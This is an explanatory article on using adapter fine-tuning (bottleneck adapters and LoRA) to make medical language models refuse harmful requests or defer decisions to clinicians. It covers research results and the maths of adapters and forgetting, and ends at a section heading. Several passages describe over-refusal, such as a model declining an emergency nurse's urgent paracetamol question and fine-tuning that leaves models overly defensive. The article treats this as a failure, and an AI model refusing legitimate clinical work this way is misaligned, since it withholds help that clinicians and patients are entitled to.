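# Adapter fine-tuning for refusal and deferral in medical language models

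## Medical language models, refusal and deferral

Adapter fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour by training a small set of new weights while the original weights stay frozen. Developers of medical language models, which answer patients' questions, summarise records and suggest diagnoses, mostly use the technique to add medical skill. They can also use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests or defer decisions to a clinician. Researchers have only begun to measure how well this works and how much medical and general knowledge the model loses as a result. Most of their studies of medical models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and few use the older bottleneck adapter.

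### From a general model to a medical one

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each batch to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of medicine in the process. Instruction tuning then trains it further on sample requests and answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text.

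Developers usually make a medical model by training a general one further on medical material. Google made its MedGemma models this way in 2025, starting from Gemma 3. The model card lists medical text, question-and-answer pairs, X-rays, skin photographs and pathology slides among the training data. The version with 4 billion weights scored 64.4% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, compared with 50.7% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. But the score on questions about synthetic patient records fell from 70.9% to 67.6%. This is a small example of forgetting, in which new training raises most scores but unintentionally lowers another. A three-point drop on one test is only weak evidence against the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which describes the models as keeping Gemma 3's general capabilities.

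### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream.

Every layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token the layer multiplies the vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. In the sentence "she stopped warfarin after the bleed", this is how the vector at "bleed" can pick up something from "warfarin". The second addition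 comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately: one matrix widens the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on it, and another matrix narrows it again. Leaving out some rescaling steps, with $h$ for the stream:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h')$$

A bottleneck adapter is a small extra module that processes the output of one of these parts, while LoRA adds a correction to the weight matrices inside them. Either kind of adapter can begin training with a contribution of zero or close to it, so the model initially behaves almost as it did before.

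### Refusing, deferring, abstaining

Refusal means declining a request because answering it would be harmful or improper. If a ward nurse asks how to reword yesterday's chart to hide a missed insulin dose, the model should refuse regardless of any further information about the patient, and perhaps point the nurse to the hospital's incident form.

Deferral means passing a decision to a clinician, with or without information to help them. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, tells a model that he started an antibiotic on Monday and has new bruises, and asks whether to halve tonight's tablet. The question is appropriate, but the answer depends on a blood test he hasn't had since Monday, and a wrong guess could cause a bleed or a clot. The model should leave the dose to his clinic or an on-call doctor that same day, and pass on what they will need: which antibiotic he is taking,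 when he started it, where the bruises are and his last test result.

Abstention means giving no answer because the model is uncertain or the question cannot be answered. For example, if a pharmacist asks for the half-life of an experimental drug whose maker has published no human data, the correct reply is "I don't know." Handing the question to a doctor wouldn't help, because the doctor doesn't know either.

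Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model refuses or defers a request it should have answered. For example, an emergency nurse asks how much paracetamol damages the liver and needs the answer quickly, because a patient has just admitted to swallowing a packet. An over-cautious model declines because the question resembles one from someone planning self-harm.

Adding "see a doctor" to an answer does not make it a refusal or a deferral. If a model tells a man on warfarin to halve his dose and see a doctor if he is worried, it has still made the dosing decision. A line that appears under every answer also doesn't distinguish patients who need a doctor from those who don't.

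This last distinction affects scores. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, counts a cautious answer with a disclaimer as one of five forms of abstention, alongside a plain "cannot assist". By that standard the bad warfarin reply could earn credit, especially under keyword matching, one of the scoring methods the survey lists. The survey also uses "abstention" more broadly than the definition above, for any withholding of an answer. Its formula takes a query $x$ and a draft answer $y$ and computes $r(x,y)$, a value between 0 (answer) and 1 (withhold), from three quantities: whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in $y$, and how well query and answer fit human values. The system withholds the answer if any of the three is zero and gives it if all three equal one. In all other cases, the designer chooses a rule to combine them.

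The nurse's chart question fails on values, and the pharmacist's question fails on answerability. The warfarin question fits the formula less well. Low confidence might stop the draft answer, but $r$ only determines whether an answer is sent. A hospital also has to decide who gets the case next, and the formula has no term for that.

### Four ways to add the behaviour

The easiest way to make a model refuse or defer is a prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. A developer can write one in minutes and withdraw it at once, but its effect depends heavily on the model. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) presented 50 synthetic patients to three general models, each patient with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence. They told the models to give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200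 situations, at least two models chose differently. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%. Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two options, diagnose or abstain. With three options, Qwen avoided some of the wrong diagnoses it made with two, but it also failed to give some of the correct ones.

Prompts can still help. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), an evaluation of medical question answering, found that giving the model an explicit option to abstain made abstention safer, whereas larger models and more elaborate prompting brought little improvement. It seems that the prompt has to offer this option, and that further instructions give developers limited control over which cases the model defers.

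A developer can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and put software around it. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a classifier proposes a diagnosis with a confidence score, and fixed rules defer the case if the score falls below a threshold, the symptoms in the text don't support the diagnosis, or the language of the note raises the risk of error. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) adds a layer that estimates uncertainty and defers low-confidence answers. On unfamiliar kinds of data, an uncalibrated model made confident errors on about 21% of high-severity questions, and the layer reduced that to nearly zero. A layer that deferred every question would also reach zero, so the error rate needs to be reported with the share of questions the system still answered.

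The remaining two routes train the behaviour into the model's weights. Full fine-tuning continues training on examples of the wanted responses and updates every weight, so it has the most freedom to change the model and the greatest risk of damaging it. In their survey, Wen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Brahman and colleagues on general models, in which full fine-tuning led to over-refusal and forgetting of general capabilities. LoRA reduced both problems while still improving abstention. In another study they cover, a small number of safety examples reduced harmful responses without hurting general ability, but too many made the model overly defensive. Wen and colleagues also report that researchers disagree about whether abstention learned on one kind of task carries over to others, so a medical developer can't assume that a general refusal dataset will be enough.

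An adapter is the other way to change a model through its weights, and much of its appeal to a hospital or small company is practical. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Full fine-tuning produces another 54 gigabytes for every variant, and training needs several times that much memory because the usual optimiser keeps several further numbers for each weight. An adapter with one percent as many weights takes about half a gigabyte, so the emergency department and the pharmacy could share one base model and each load its own adapter. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models...*, a systematic review of 35 clinical studies, found that LoRA and its memory-saving variant QLoRA were the de facto standard for this kind of training. They add that these methods let institutions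 adapt small open models on their own premises, with less expense and less exposure of patient data, and that a few hundred good examples were often enough for a single clinical task.

Adapters are also attractive because they can be removed. If an adapter makes the model refuse too much, the hospital can unload it to restore the original base model exactly. With LoRA, this requires keeping a copy of the original weights if the adapter is merged into them. Being removable is a weakness when the adapter is there for safety, because anyone who has the files can run the model without it.

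### MedGemma as a starting point

The developer documentation for Google's *MedGemma* suggests prompting the model, fine-tuning it, or using it as one tool inside a larger system. For fine-tuning, it points to an example notebook that uses LoRA. Google asks developers to validate whatever they build on their own use case, to the same standard whether they changed the prompt or the weights.

That notebook belongs to the first generation of MedGemma. Google released the second on December 3, 2026, and *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a base for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. The small model scores 82.3% on MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to *MedGemma 2* (Redacción Médica, 2026). *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers may download and adapt the weights under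 Google's licence terms, and that they have already published more than 1,000 derivatives of the MedGemma family. Jacaranda Health has fine-tuned MedGemma for a maternal-health text service in Tanzania, and the hospital AIIMS New Delhi is adapting it for outpatient triage. A model that never defers a case could do serious harm in either setting.

Google's safety testing of the first generation gives such developers little guidance, because none of its four categories covers handing a case to a clinician. The model card lists the categories as child safety, content safety, representational harms and general medical harms, and reports minimal policy violations.

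### What evidence exists

The research base is weak even apart from refusal. Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, and they call for future work to test whether a system recognises when to abstain. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare, distinguishes abstaining because of uncertainty from abstaining for safety, and finds that most mechanisms for either are auxiliary tools outside the model. Training abstention into the model's weights, with or without an adapter, is less common.

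Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that uses bottleneck adapters to teach a medical language model to defer. Researchers do use these adapters in clinical text classifiers, as in *Using Bottleneck Adapters to Identify Cancer in Clinical Notes under Low-Resource Constraints* (2022). *Fed-XLM-R* sorts mental-health messages by triage level with adapters of about 2.4 million weights, under one percent of the model. Sorting messages by urgency is a useful step towards deferral, but these systems output a label rather than an answer they could withhold.

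The nearest match is a Mayo Clinic study by Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. They trained adapters inside a frozen general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 450 questions and answers about recovery after surgery. They describe the adapters as having a bottleneck dimension of 16, but that number could also be a LoRA rank, since they trained through Google's Vertex AI service and did not build the modules themselves. Training took 30 to 45 minutes. Three clinicians, who did not know which system had produced each answer, graded replies to 150 questions: 100 routine ones, 20 emergencies that called for escalation and 30 unrelated to postoperative care. The adapted model got 92.7% right overall, compared with 68% for the unmodified one, and also did better on safety and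 refusal.

Two features of the design make it hard to credit the adapter with that last result. All 50 emergency and off-topic questions also appeared, word for word, in the validation set that the team used to choose its final model. The unmodified Gemini received only the question, while the other systems also received instructions in the prompt. One of those systems had no adapter but looked up passages from patient-education material before answering. It scored 91.3% overall, so the instructions and the reference text may account for much of the gain.

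## The bottleneck adapter and how it changes a frozen model

The term "bottleneck dimension" in the Mayo Clinic study comes from an adapter that Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, mostly at Google, described in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). They designed it with a cloud service in mind, where customers arrive one after another, each with a new text-classification task. To avoid storing a complete model for every customer, they kept one shared model and gave each task its own small set of extra weights. Rebuffi and colleagues had tried this idea in image recognition two years earlier.

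The base model was BERT, a transformer from 2018 that reads a passage and produces vectors but doesn't write replies. For each task, a small output layer called a head turns one of these vectors into a label such as "spam". The results below are therefore mostly about classification, although the adapter works the same way inside a model that writes answers.

### Inside the module

The adapter takes a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, squeezes it down to $m$ numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the original vector:

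$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h + b_{\text{down}}) + b_{\text{up}}$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, and $W_{\text{up}}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns. The two $b$ terms are biases, constants that training also adjusts. The bottleneck dimension $m$ is much smaller than $d$. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

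Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in every transformer layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each adapter works on the output of its part before the layer adds that output to the residual stream. With $s$ for the stream and $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the two adapters, and leaving out the rescaling steps again:

$$s' = s + A_1(\mathrm{Attention}(s)), \qquad s'' = s' + A_2(\mathrm{FeedForward}(s'))$$

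So the $h$ in the adapter's own equation is the output of attention or of the feed-forward part, and not the whole stream.

Training changes the adapters, the head and the layer normalisation, while all the attention and feed-forward matrices stay frozen. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. It has only about 40,000 weights in the smaller version of BERT. Retraining them without adapters lowered performance by about 3.5% on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and by 4% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

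### A worked example

In a small example, an adapter with a one-dimensional bottleneck, ReLU and no biases acts on vectors of two numbers. With $W_{\text{down}} = (0.5, 0.5)$, it first computes half the sum of the two entries.

Suppose $W_{\text{up}}$ is zero before training. For $h = (1, 2)$, the bottleneck value is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$. The adapter multiplies this by zero and adds nothing to $h$, so the output is still $(1, 2)$.

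Suppose training has moved $W_{\text{up}}$ to $(0.2, -0.4)$. The bottleneck value is still 1.5, so the adapter adds $1.5 \times (0.2, -0.4) = (0.3, -0.6)$, and the vector becomes $(1.3, 1.4)$. But for $h = (1, -2)$, the bottleneck value is $-0.5$. ReLU turns that into zero, so the vector passes through unchanged even though the adapter has been trained.

$W_{\text{down}}$ measures how far a vector points in some direction, ReLU sets the result to zero if it is negative, and $W_{\text{up}}$ determines what to add if it is positive. A real adapter has $m$ such detectors side by side. One detector might respond to requests to falsify a chart and stay at zero for ordinary questions about insulin, but the design doesn't guarantee this. Training only rewards the right output on the training examples, and a detector that responds to any mention of an overdose could do well on those while also pushing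 the model to refuse an emergency nurse who asks about paracetamol overdose.

The bottleneck also limits what the adapter can add, because every addition, apart from the constant $b_{\text{up}}$, is a weighted sum of the $m$ columns of $W_{\text{up}}$. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes this limit for adapters and related methods. With $m = 64$ in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, each adapter can shift a vector along at most 64 independent directions, though the shift along any of them can be large.

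### Starting close to nothing

Houlsby and colleagues fill both matrices with small random numbers (standard deviation 0.01) rather than setting $W_{\text{up}}$ to exactly zero, so each adapter initially returns nearly the vector it received. With ReLU, setting both matrices and the biases to zero would prevent either matrix from changing during training, because the updates to each depend on the other being nonzero. Setting just one matrix to zero is fine.

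Houlsby and colleagues tested initial adapter weights with standard deviations from 0.0000001 to 1 on MNLI and CoLA. Performance held up for standard deviations below 0.01 but worsened when the initial weights were too large, particularly on CoLA. Large random additions in every layer distort the vectors that the frozen matrices were trained to handle. Houlsby and colleagues report that a model may fail to train if it starts too far from its original behaviour.

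### How many weights it adds

One adapter has $md$ weights in each matrix, $m$ in the first bias and $d$ in the second, which makes

$$2md + d + m$$

Houlsby and colleagues call this the number of weights added per layer, but their totals fit only if it is the number per adapter. The larger BERT has 24 layers, each with two adapters, and vectors of 1,024 entries. With $m = 64$, each adapter has 132,160 weights, so all 48 have 6.3 million, or 1.9% of the model. That is close to the 2.1% they report, which also includes the normalisation weights. If each layer added only 132,160 weights, the total would be under 1%.

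In a more recent model with $d = 4096$ and 32 layers, an adapter with $m = 64$ has $2 \times 64 \times 4096 + 4096 + 64 = 528{,}448$ weights. Two adapters per layer make 64 in total, with about 33.8 million weights, roughly 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### What it achieved on text tasks

Houlsby and colleagues first compared adapters with full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that includes CoLA and MNLI. They then added 17 public classification tasks, such as sorting newsgroup posts and spotting spam, and SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question inside a Wikipedia paragraph.

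| Test | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Weights trained per task, as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, best adapter size for each task | 80.4 | 80.0 | 3.6% |
| GLUE, bottleneck of 64 for every task | 80.4 | 79.6 | 2.1% |
| 17 further tasks | 73.7 | 73.3 | 1.14% |
| SQuAD, bottleneck of 64 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 2% |

The storage saving is large. Full fine-tuning needs 17 copies of BERT for the 17 further tasks, and adapters need the equivalent of 1.19.

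Adapters did worse than full fine-tuning on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On the spam task, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.1%, with a lot of variation between runs. But on RTE, a small GLUE test of whether one sentence implies another, adapters scored 1.4 points higher. Training only the top few layers, with the number chosen for each task, averaged 74.0 on the 17 tasks, which was also better than full fine-tuning. Training on GLUE was unstable, so Houlsby and colleagues ran it five times with different random seeds and kept the run that did best on validation data. A hospital that trains an adapter only once may get a worse result.

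The best evidence that small modules help when placed throughout the model comes from comparing them with training only the top of the model. On MNLI, retraining only the top layer of the smaller BERT changed about 9 million weights and reached 77.8% accuracy. Adapters with a bottleneck of 64 used about 2 million weights across all the layers and reached 83.7%, compared with 84.4% for full fine-tuning.

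Bottleneck size had surprisingly little effect on GLUE, where average validation accuracy was 86.2% with a bottleneck of 8, 85.8% with 64 and 85.7% with 256. But in Prabha and colleagues' postoperative study, dimensions of 2, 4 and 8 gave weaker validation results than 16. They didn't try anything larger for fear of overfitting to 450 examples. Picking one of a few labels probably takes fewer dimensions than writing advice about a wound, but the two studies' models and data are too different to confirm this.

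Training time is less predictable than storage. In *Comparative Analysis of Efficient Adapter-Based Fine-Tuning of State-of-the-Art Transformer Models* (2025), one of the more favourable reports, bottleneck adapters reached at least 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy in at most 70% of the time on ELECTRA, a BERT-like model. Keeping 90% of the accuracy can still mean a big loss, such as a fall from 80% to 72%. He and colleagues found that their best design took between 100% and 150% of full fine-tuning's training time because it needed more passes through the data.

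### Which layers do the work

To see which adapters mattered, Houlsby and colleagues removed some from a trained model and tested it again without retraining. They used the smaller BERT on MNLI and CoLA. Removing the adapters from any single layer lowered performance by at most 2%. On MNLI, removing them from all of the lowest five layers made almost no difference, while adapters in the higher layers had more influence. They suggest that this is because lower layers extract features that many tasks share, while higher layers build task-specific ones.

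Removing every adapter reduced accuracy to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, which is what a model gets by always choosing the most common label. BERT's frozen weights were intact, but the classification head had been trained on vectors that the adapters had altered. Without the adapters, it received different vectors, and training had also changed the normalisation layers they passed through.

### What freezing preserves

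Freezing guarantees that training leaves the base model's stored weights unchanged. If the developer removes the adapter, restores the original head and undoes any retraining of the normalisation layers, the model computes exactly what it did before. The pharmacy can also train a second adapter without changing how the emergency department's adapter works.

An adapter can change the model's activations (the vectors it computes while it runs) and its answers, even though the original weights stay frozen. Suppose an adapter in layer 5 shifts the vector at the word "bleed". Layer 6 multiplies the shifted vector by its frozen query matrix and gets a different query, so attention may pick up less from "warfarin" earlier in the sentence. The model may then fail to mention the link between warfarin and bleeding, although the weights that encode it are unchanged. A small adapter can also have this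 effect, because dozens of later layers process each shift and can magnify it.

Houlsby and colleagues write that an adapted model "has perfect memory of previous tasks". This is correct in the setting they describe, where a cloud service loads the adapter of whichever customer sent the text, so training on a twentieth task doesn't change the score on the first. This follows from the setup, and they ran no experiment to show it. They also didn't test a model on one task while another task's adapter was active, or check whether an adapted BERT could still do what it learned in pretraining, such as filling in missing words. Their claim holds when the right adapter is always loaded, but it isn't evidence that a model with its adapter switched on has forgotten nothing.

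A hospital can easily load different adapters for different departments, but it can't load a refusal adapter only for harmful requests, because the adapter is supposed to be what recognises them. If a separate classifier could recognise them reliably, the hospital could let the classifier refuse and leave the model alone. So a refusal or deferral adapter has to stay on for everything, including discharge summaries and questions about half-lives, and any damage it does to ordinary answers will reach the people who use them.

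Later work that repeats the claim tends to lose the distinction between preserving a model's weights and preserving its abilities. In their survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models*, Fichtl, Vladika and Groh (2024) write that adapters can avoid catastrophic forgetting, a sudden collapse in earlier abilities, because the new task gets new weights. This explains why the old weights survive, but the old abilities also depend on the activations. The survey also cites a 2024 study by Alabi and colleagues, which found that adapters largely preserve the structure of the base model's internal representations. This finding is more relevant because it concerns the running model, but "largely" leaves room for some loss, and only tests with the adapter switched on can measure it.

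### Later placements

Researchers soon tried fewer adapters and other positions. Pfeiffer and colleagues kept only the adapter after the feed-forward part, which halves the number of added weights. Another version, the parallel adapter, takes the same input as the attention or feed-forward part rather than that part's output, and the layer adds the two results together.

The number and placement of adapters barely affect average scores on standard language tests. *Adapters* (Poth, Sterz and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library that offers ten methods and lets developers add, activate and delete named adapters in a model. Over 11 tasks, one adapter per layer and two per layer both averaged 85.74, and parallel adapters averaged 85.81. The differences on individual tasks were much larger. On Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice reading test, parallel adapters scored 80.1 and the other two about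 70, while on CoLA one adapter per layer scored 71.2 and the others about 64. Poth and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on training settings, so someone else's average is a poor basis for choosing a placement.

The choice between parallel and sequential adapters seems to matter more when a model has to write text. He and colleagues tested both on summarising news articles and translating English into Romanian. With the same number of weights, parallel adapters beside the feed-forward part scored 20.7 on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, against 20.0 for the usual sequential kind. In translation they scored 36.4 against 35.6 on a similar measure called BLEU. Houlsby and colleagues had seen no real benefit from parallel adapters, but they tested them on BERT.

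The same experiments suggest that adapters don't always match full fine-tuning. On MNLI, He and colleagues found a gap of only 0.4 points when training 0.5% of the weights, similar to what Houlsby and colleagues had found. But on summarising and translating, where full fine-tuning scored 21.9 and 37.3, existing methods fell well short even with ten times as many trainable weights. He and colleagues eventually closed the gap by combining a large parallel adapter at the feed-forward part with a few trainable vectors at attention, which together amounted to 6.7% of the model's weights. The summarising and translating results are a better guide than the GLUE scores for a medical model that explains why it is handing over a case, because such a model has to write.

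### LoRA: an adapter that folds into the weights

Take a parallel adapter, drop the nonlinear function and attach it to a single weight matrix, and the result is LoRA, as He and colleagues point out. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from a frozen matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. They add a trainable correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

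If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ plays the same role as the bottleneck dimension. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by $r$ means the developer doesn't have to retune everything when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is initially zero and the model's outputs are unchanged.

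Hu and colleagues mostly attached LoRA to the query and value matrices in attention. In a 32-layer model where both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA with a rank of 64 adds 33.6 million weights, almost the same number as the bottleneck adapters counted above. Developers often use much lower ranks, such as 8, which adds 4.2 million.

The numbers from the worked example show what the missing nonlinearity changes. Let $A = (0.5, 0.5)$, let $B$ be the column $(0.2, -0.4)$, and set $\alpha/r$ to 1. Then

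$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ -0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the LoRA update adds $(0.3, -0.6)$, just as the bottleneck adapter did. For $(1, -2)$, which the bottleneck adapter left unchanged, it adds $(-0.1, 0.2)$. Without ReLU, the correction applies to every input except those for which $A$ gives exactly zero. The rest of the model is still nonlinear, so a model with LoRA can learn to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, but not within a single module, as the bottleneck adapter can with ReLU.

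After training with LoRA, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$, since they have the same shape, and store only the sum. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged this way because of its ReLU. Suppose the adapter adds $(0.3, -0.6)$ for the input $(1, 2)$ but nothing for $(-1, -2)$, because ReLU blocks it. A matrix that adds $(0.3, -0.6)$ for $(1, 2)$ must add $(-0.3, 0.6)$ for $(-1, -2)$, so no matrix can reproduce what the adapter does. Without ReLU, the developer could multiply the adapter into the matrix just before it.

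#### Speed

A model with LoRA merged into its weights runs exactly as fast as the original, but a bottleneck adapter slows the model while it is attached. *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning*, a study of news classification, also notes this slowdown. Hu and colleagues measured it on a medium-sized GPT-2, an early text-writing model. One pass through one 128-token text took 19.8 milliseconds with LoRA merged, 23.9 with one adapter per layer and 25.8 with two, which is 30% slower than with LoRA.

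That slowdown is large for modules with so few weights. Graphics processors are fast because they do many multiplications at once, but each adapter can start only after the previous step finishes, and the next step can't start until the adapter is done. With 16 texts of 256 tokens at a time, the processor had more to do at every step, and the slowdown from two adapters per layer fell to 8.4%. A clinician waiting for one reply is closer to the first case. The exact percentages come from a small model on 2021 hardware and won't carry over to a model with 27 billion weights.

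#### Removal

LoRA is as easy to unload as a bottleneck adapter if the developer keeps it separate from the base weights, though the model then runs somewhat slower. Once it has been merged into the weights, Hu and colleagues suggest subtracting $BA$ to recover the original. This is exact in theory, but computers round stored weights, so adding and then subtracting can leave tiny differences. Keeping a saved copy of the base model is therefore safer.

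Folding also makes it awkward to serve several groups at once. If the emergency department and the pharmacy share one base model, their LoRA adapters have to stay outside the weights, or the server must swap one for the other between requests. On the other hand, someone who receives only the folded model has no separate safety module to delete, though this offers little protection when the base model is public, as MedGemma is.

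#### Quality at the same size

LoRA also tends to score higher for the same number of weights. Hu and colleagues gave both methods about 0.8 million weights in RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, and used Houlsby and colleagues' training setup. LoRA averaged 88.6 over eight GLUE tasks, and bottleneck adapters, two per layer, averaged 86.4. Most of that difference comes from RTE, where LoRA scored 85.2 and the adapters 72.9. Without RTE, LoRA averages 89.1 and the adapters 88.3. The single-adapter design of Pfeiffer and colleagues came closer to LoRA, averaging 87.9 over all eight tasks.

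Hu and colleagues were testing their own invention, so an independent comparison is helpful. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) tunes the learning rate separately for each method, though its task, predicting brain activity from a neural network, is far from medicine. Bottleneck adapters with 8.5 million weights achieved 79% of the improvement over the frozen model that LoRA achieved with 8.9 million. The shortfall was about ten times the variation between random seeds.

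Speed, folding and these scores largely explain why developers of medical models now mostly use LoRA. None of them is a reason to expect LoRA to produce better refusals, and freezing the base model guarantees no more with LoRA than with a bottleneck adapter.

### Bottleneck adapters on clinical text

Medical researchers have mostly used bottleneck adapters to add knowledge or sort documents. Fichtl and colleagues list several biomedical systems, including KEBLM and MoP, whose adapters store facts from UMLS, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. The developers tested these systems on tasks such as answering medical questions and matching terms to database entries, but not on refusal.

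The least encouraging clinical result comes from a children's hospital in Montreal, where Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to detect heart failure from 5,444 short French notes written during patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. Despite its title, *The Impact of LoRA Adapters on LLMs for Clinical Text Classification* compares four structures other than LoRA: a plain bottleneck adapter, one with added normalisation, one with a gate that controls how much of its output gets through, and a small attention module. Each was added to three French biomedical models.

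In one set of experiments, the researchers trained the whole model together with the added module. Nothing stayed frozen, so this wasn't adapter fine-tuning in the usual sense. No structure beat ordinary full fine-tuning on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When they froze the model and trained only the added parts, F1 fell to between 0.58 and 0.75, compared with 0.86 or 0.87 for full fine-tuning. One combination caught only 49% of the heart failure cases. Freezing didn't reliably save time either, as those runs took 22 to 54 hours and full fine-tuning took 32 to 45. A small transformer trained from scratch reached an F1 of 0.84 in about seven minutes.

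This is a far bigger loss than the 0.4 points in the original GLUE experiments, and some of it may come from the setup. To imitate a hospital with little computing power, Le and colleagues used one graphics card with 2 gigabytes of memory, which forced them to cut notes off at 256 tokens. They also describe the trainable parts as layers "appended" to the model. In a model the size of the smaller BERT, two adapters with their bottleneck of 512 in each of 12 layers would need about 19 million weights, but they list 1.8 million for the plain version. They seem to have put one or two modules at the end of the model, where they couldn't influence the earlier layers. If so, the experiment is a poor test of the design by Houlsby and colleagues, though it does show the risk of making small additions to a frozen model.

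A module at the end can work well when the frozen model already produces useful vectors. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned hospital admissions into text, ran them through a frozen MedGemma with 27 billion weights, and averaged the final vectors into one vector of 5,376 numbers per admission. A linear classifier then predicted the main diagnosis from this vector. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, and tested on MIMIC-III, an older database from the same institution with different diagnosis codes and writing styles. Accuracy on MIMIC-III ranged from 50.1% to 88.7%, depending on whether the input was notes, structured data such as laboratory results, or both.

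They then placed one bottleneck adapter between MedGemma's output and the classifier, and trained only the adapter on labelled MIMIC-III cases:

$$\hat{h} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h + W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h)\big)$$

The bottleneck has 256 dimensions, which makes 2.8 million weights. $W_{\text{up}}$ starts at zero, but the normalisation around the sum changes the vector that reaches the classifier even before training. In a test with three diagnosis categories, accuracy rose to 92.5%. It was already 91.3% with 361 labelled admissions for training and another 1,544 for deciding when to stop.

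Liu and colleagues compare this with 85.5% for LAAT, an older neural network for assigning diagnosis codes. The comparison was uneven, since LAAT received only the notes while the adapter's input also included medications and laboratory results. LAAT also had just 4,600 weights to retrain. The rise on new records is more convincing than the win over LAAT, although part of that rise may come from having fewer labels to choose from than the unadapted classifier, which could pick any of seven.

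This adapter comes after MedGemma's last layer, so it doesn't change any activation inside the model or any text the model would write. It therefore couldn't make MedGemma write a refusal, but a hospital could use such an adapter to flag an admission for a clinician by changing the admission's label.

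## Whether adapters keep general knowledge: four comparisons with full fine-tuning

Adapter training leaves a model's original weights unchanged, but with the adapter on, the model can still get worse at things it could do before. Four studies measured this by training the same model separately with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. None used bottleneck adapters or taught a model to refuse or defer. The models trained with LoRA lost between almost none and half of their earlier performance. Much of that variation comes from how much new material they had learned.

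### How researchers measure forgetting

The simplest method is to give the model a test unrelated to the new training, once before and once after, and subtract the scores. But if the model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, its score stays the same, though a pharmacist who relied on one of the lost answers would notice. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore compares answers question by question and counts those that change from right to wrong.

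Some of those changes are luck. On a test with four options, a guesser gets one question right for every three wrong, so a model that answers 30% of questions wrongly has probably guessed another 10% correctly. If it is still wrong on 30% after training, about 3% of all questions (30% of that 10%) will change from right to wrong by chance. With $k$ options and accuracy $a$, the general formula is

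$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

The paper subtracts this amount from the observed forgetting. The formula assumes that the model's guesses before and after training are independent, so it overestimates the forgetting due to chance if the model tends to repeat its guesses.

Researchers also measure the model's loss on ordinary text like its pretraining data. Loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. It detects small changes that an exam would miss, but a hospital can't tell from a rise in loss which knowledge is gone.

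Under any measure of forgetting, a fair comparison requires that the two models have learned about the same amount, because an adapter that has learned nothing causes no forgetting. The four studies differ a good deal in how well they meet this condition.

### Code and mathematics on Llama 2

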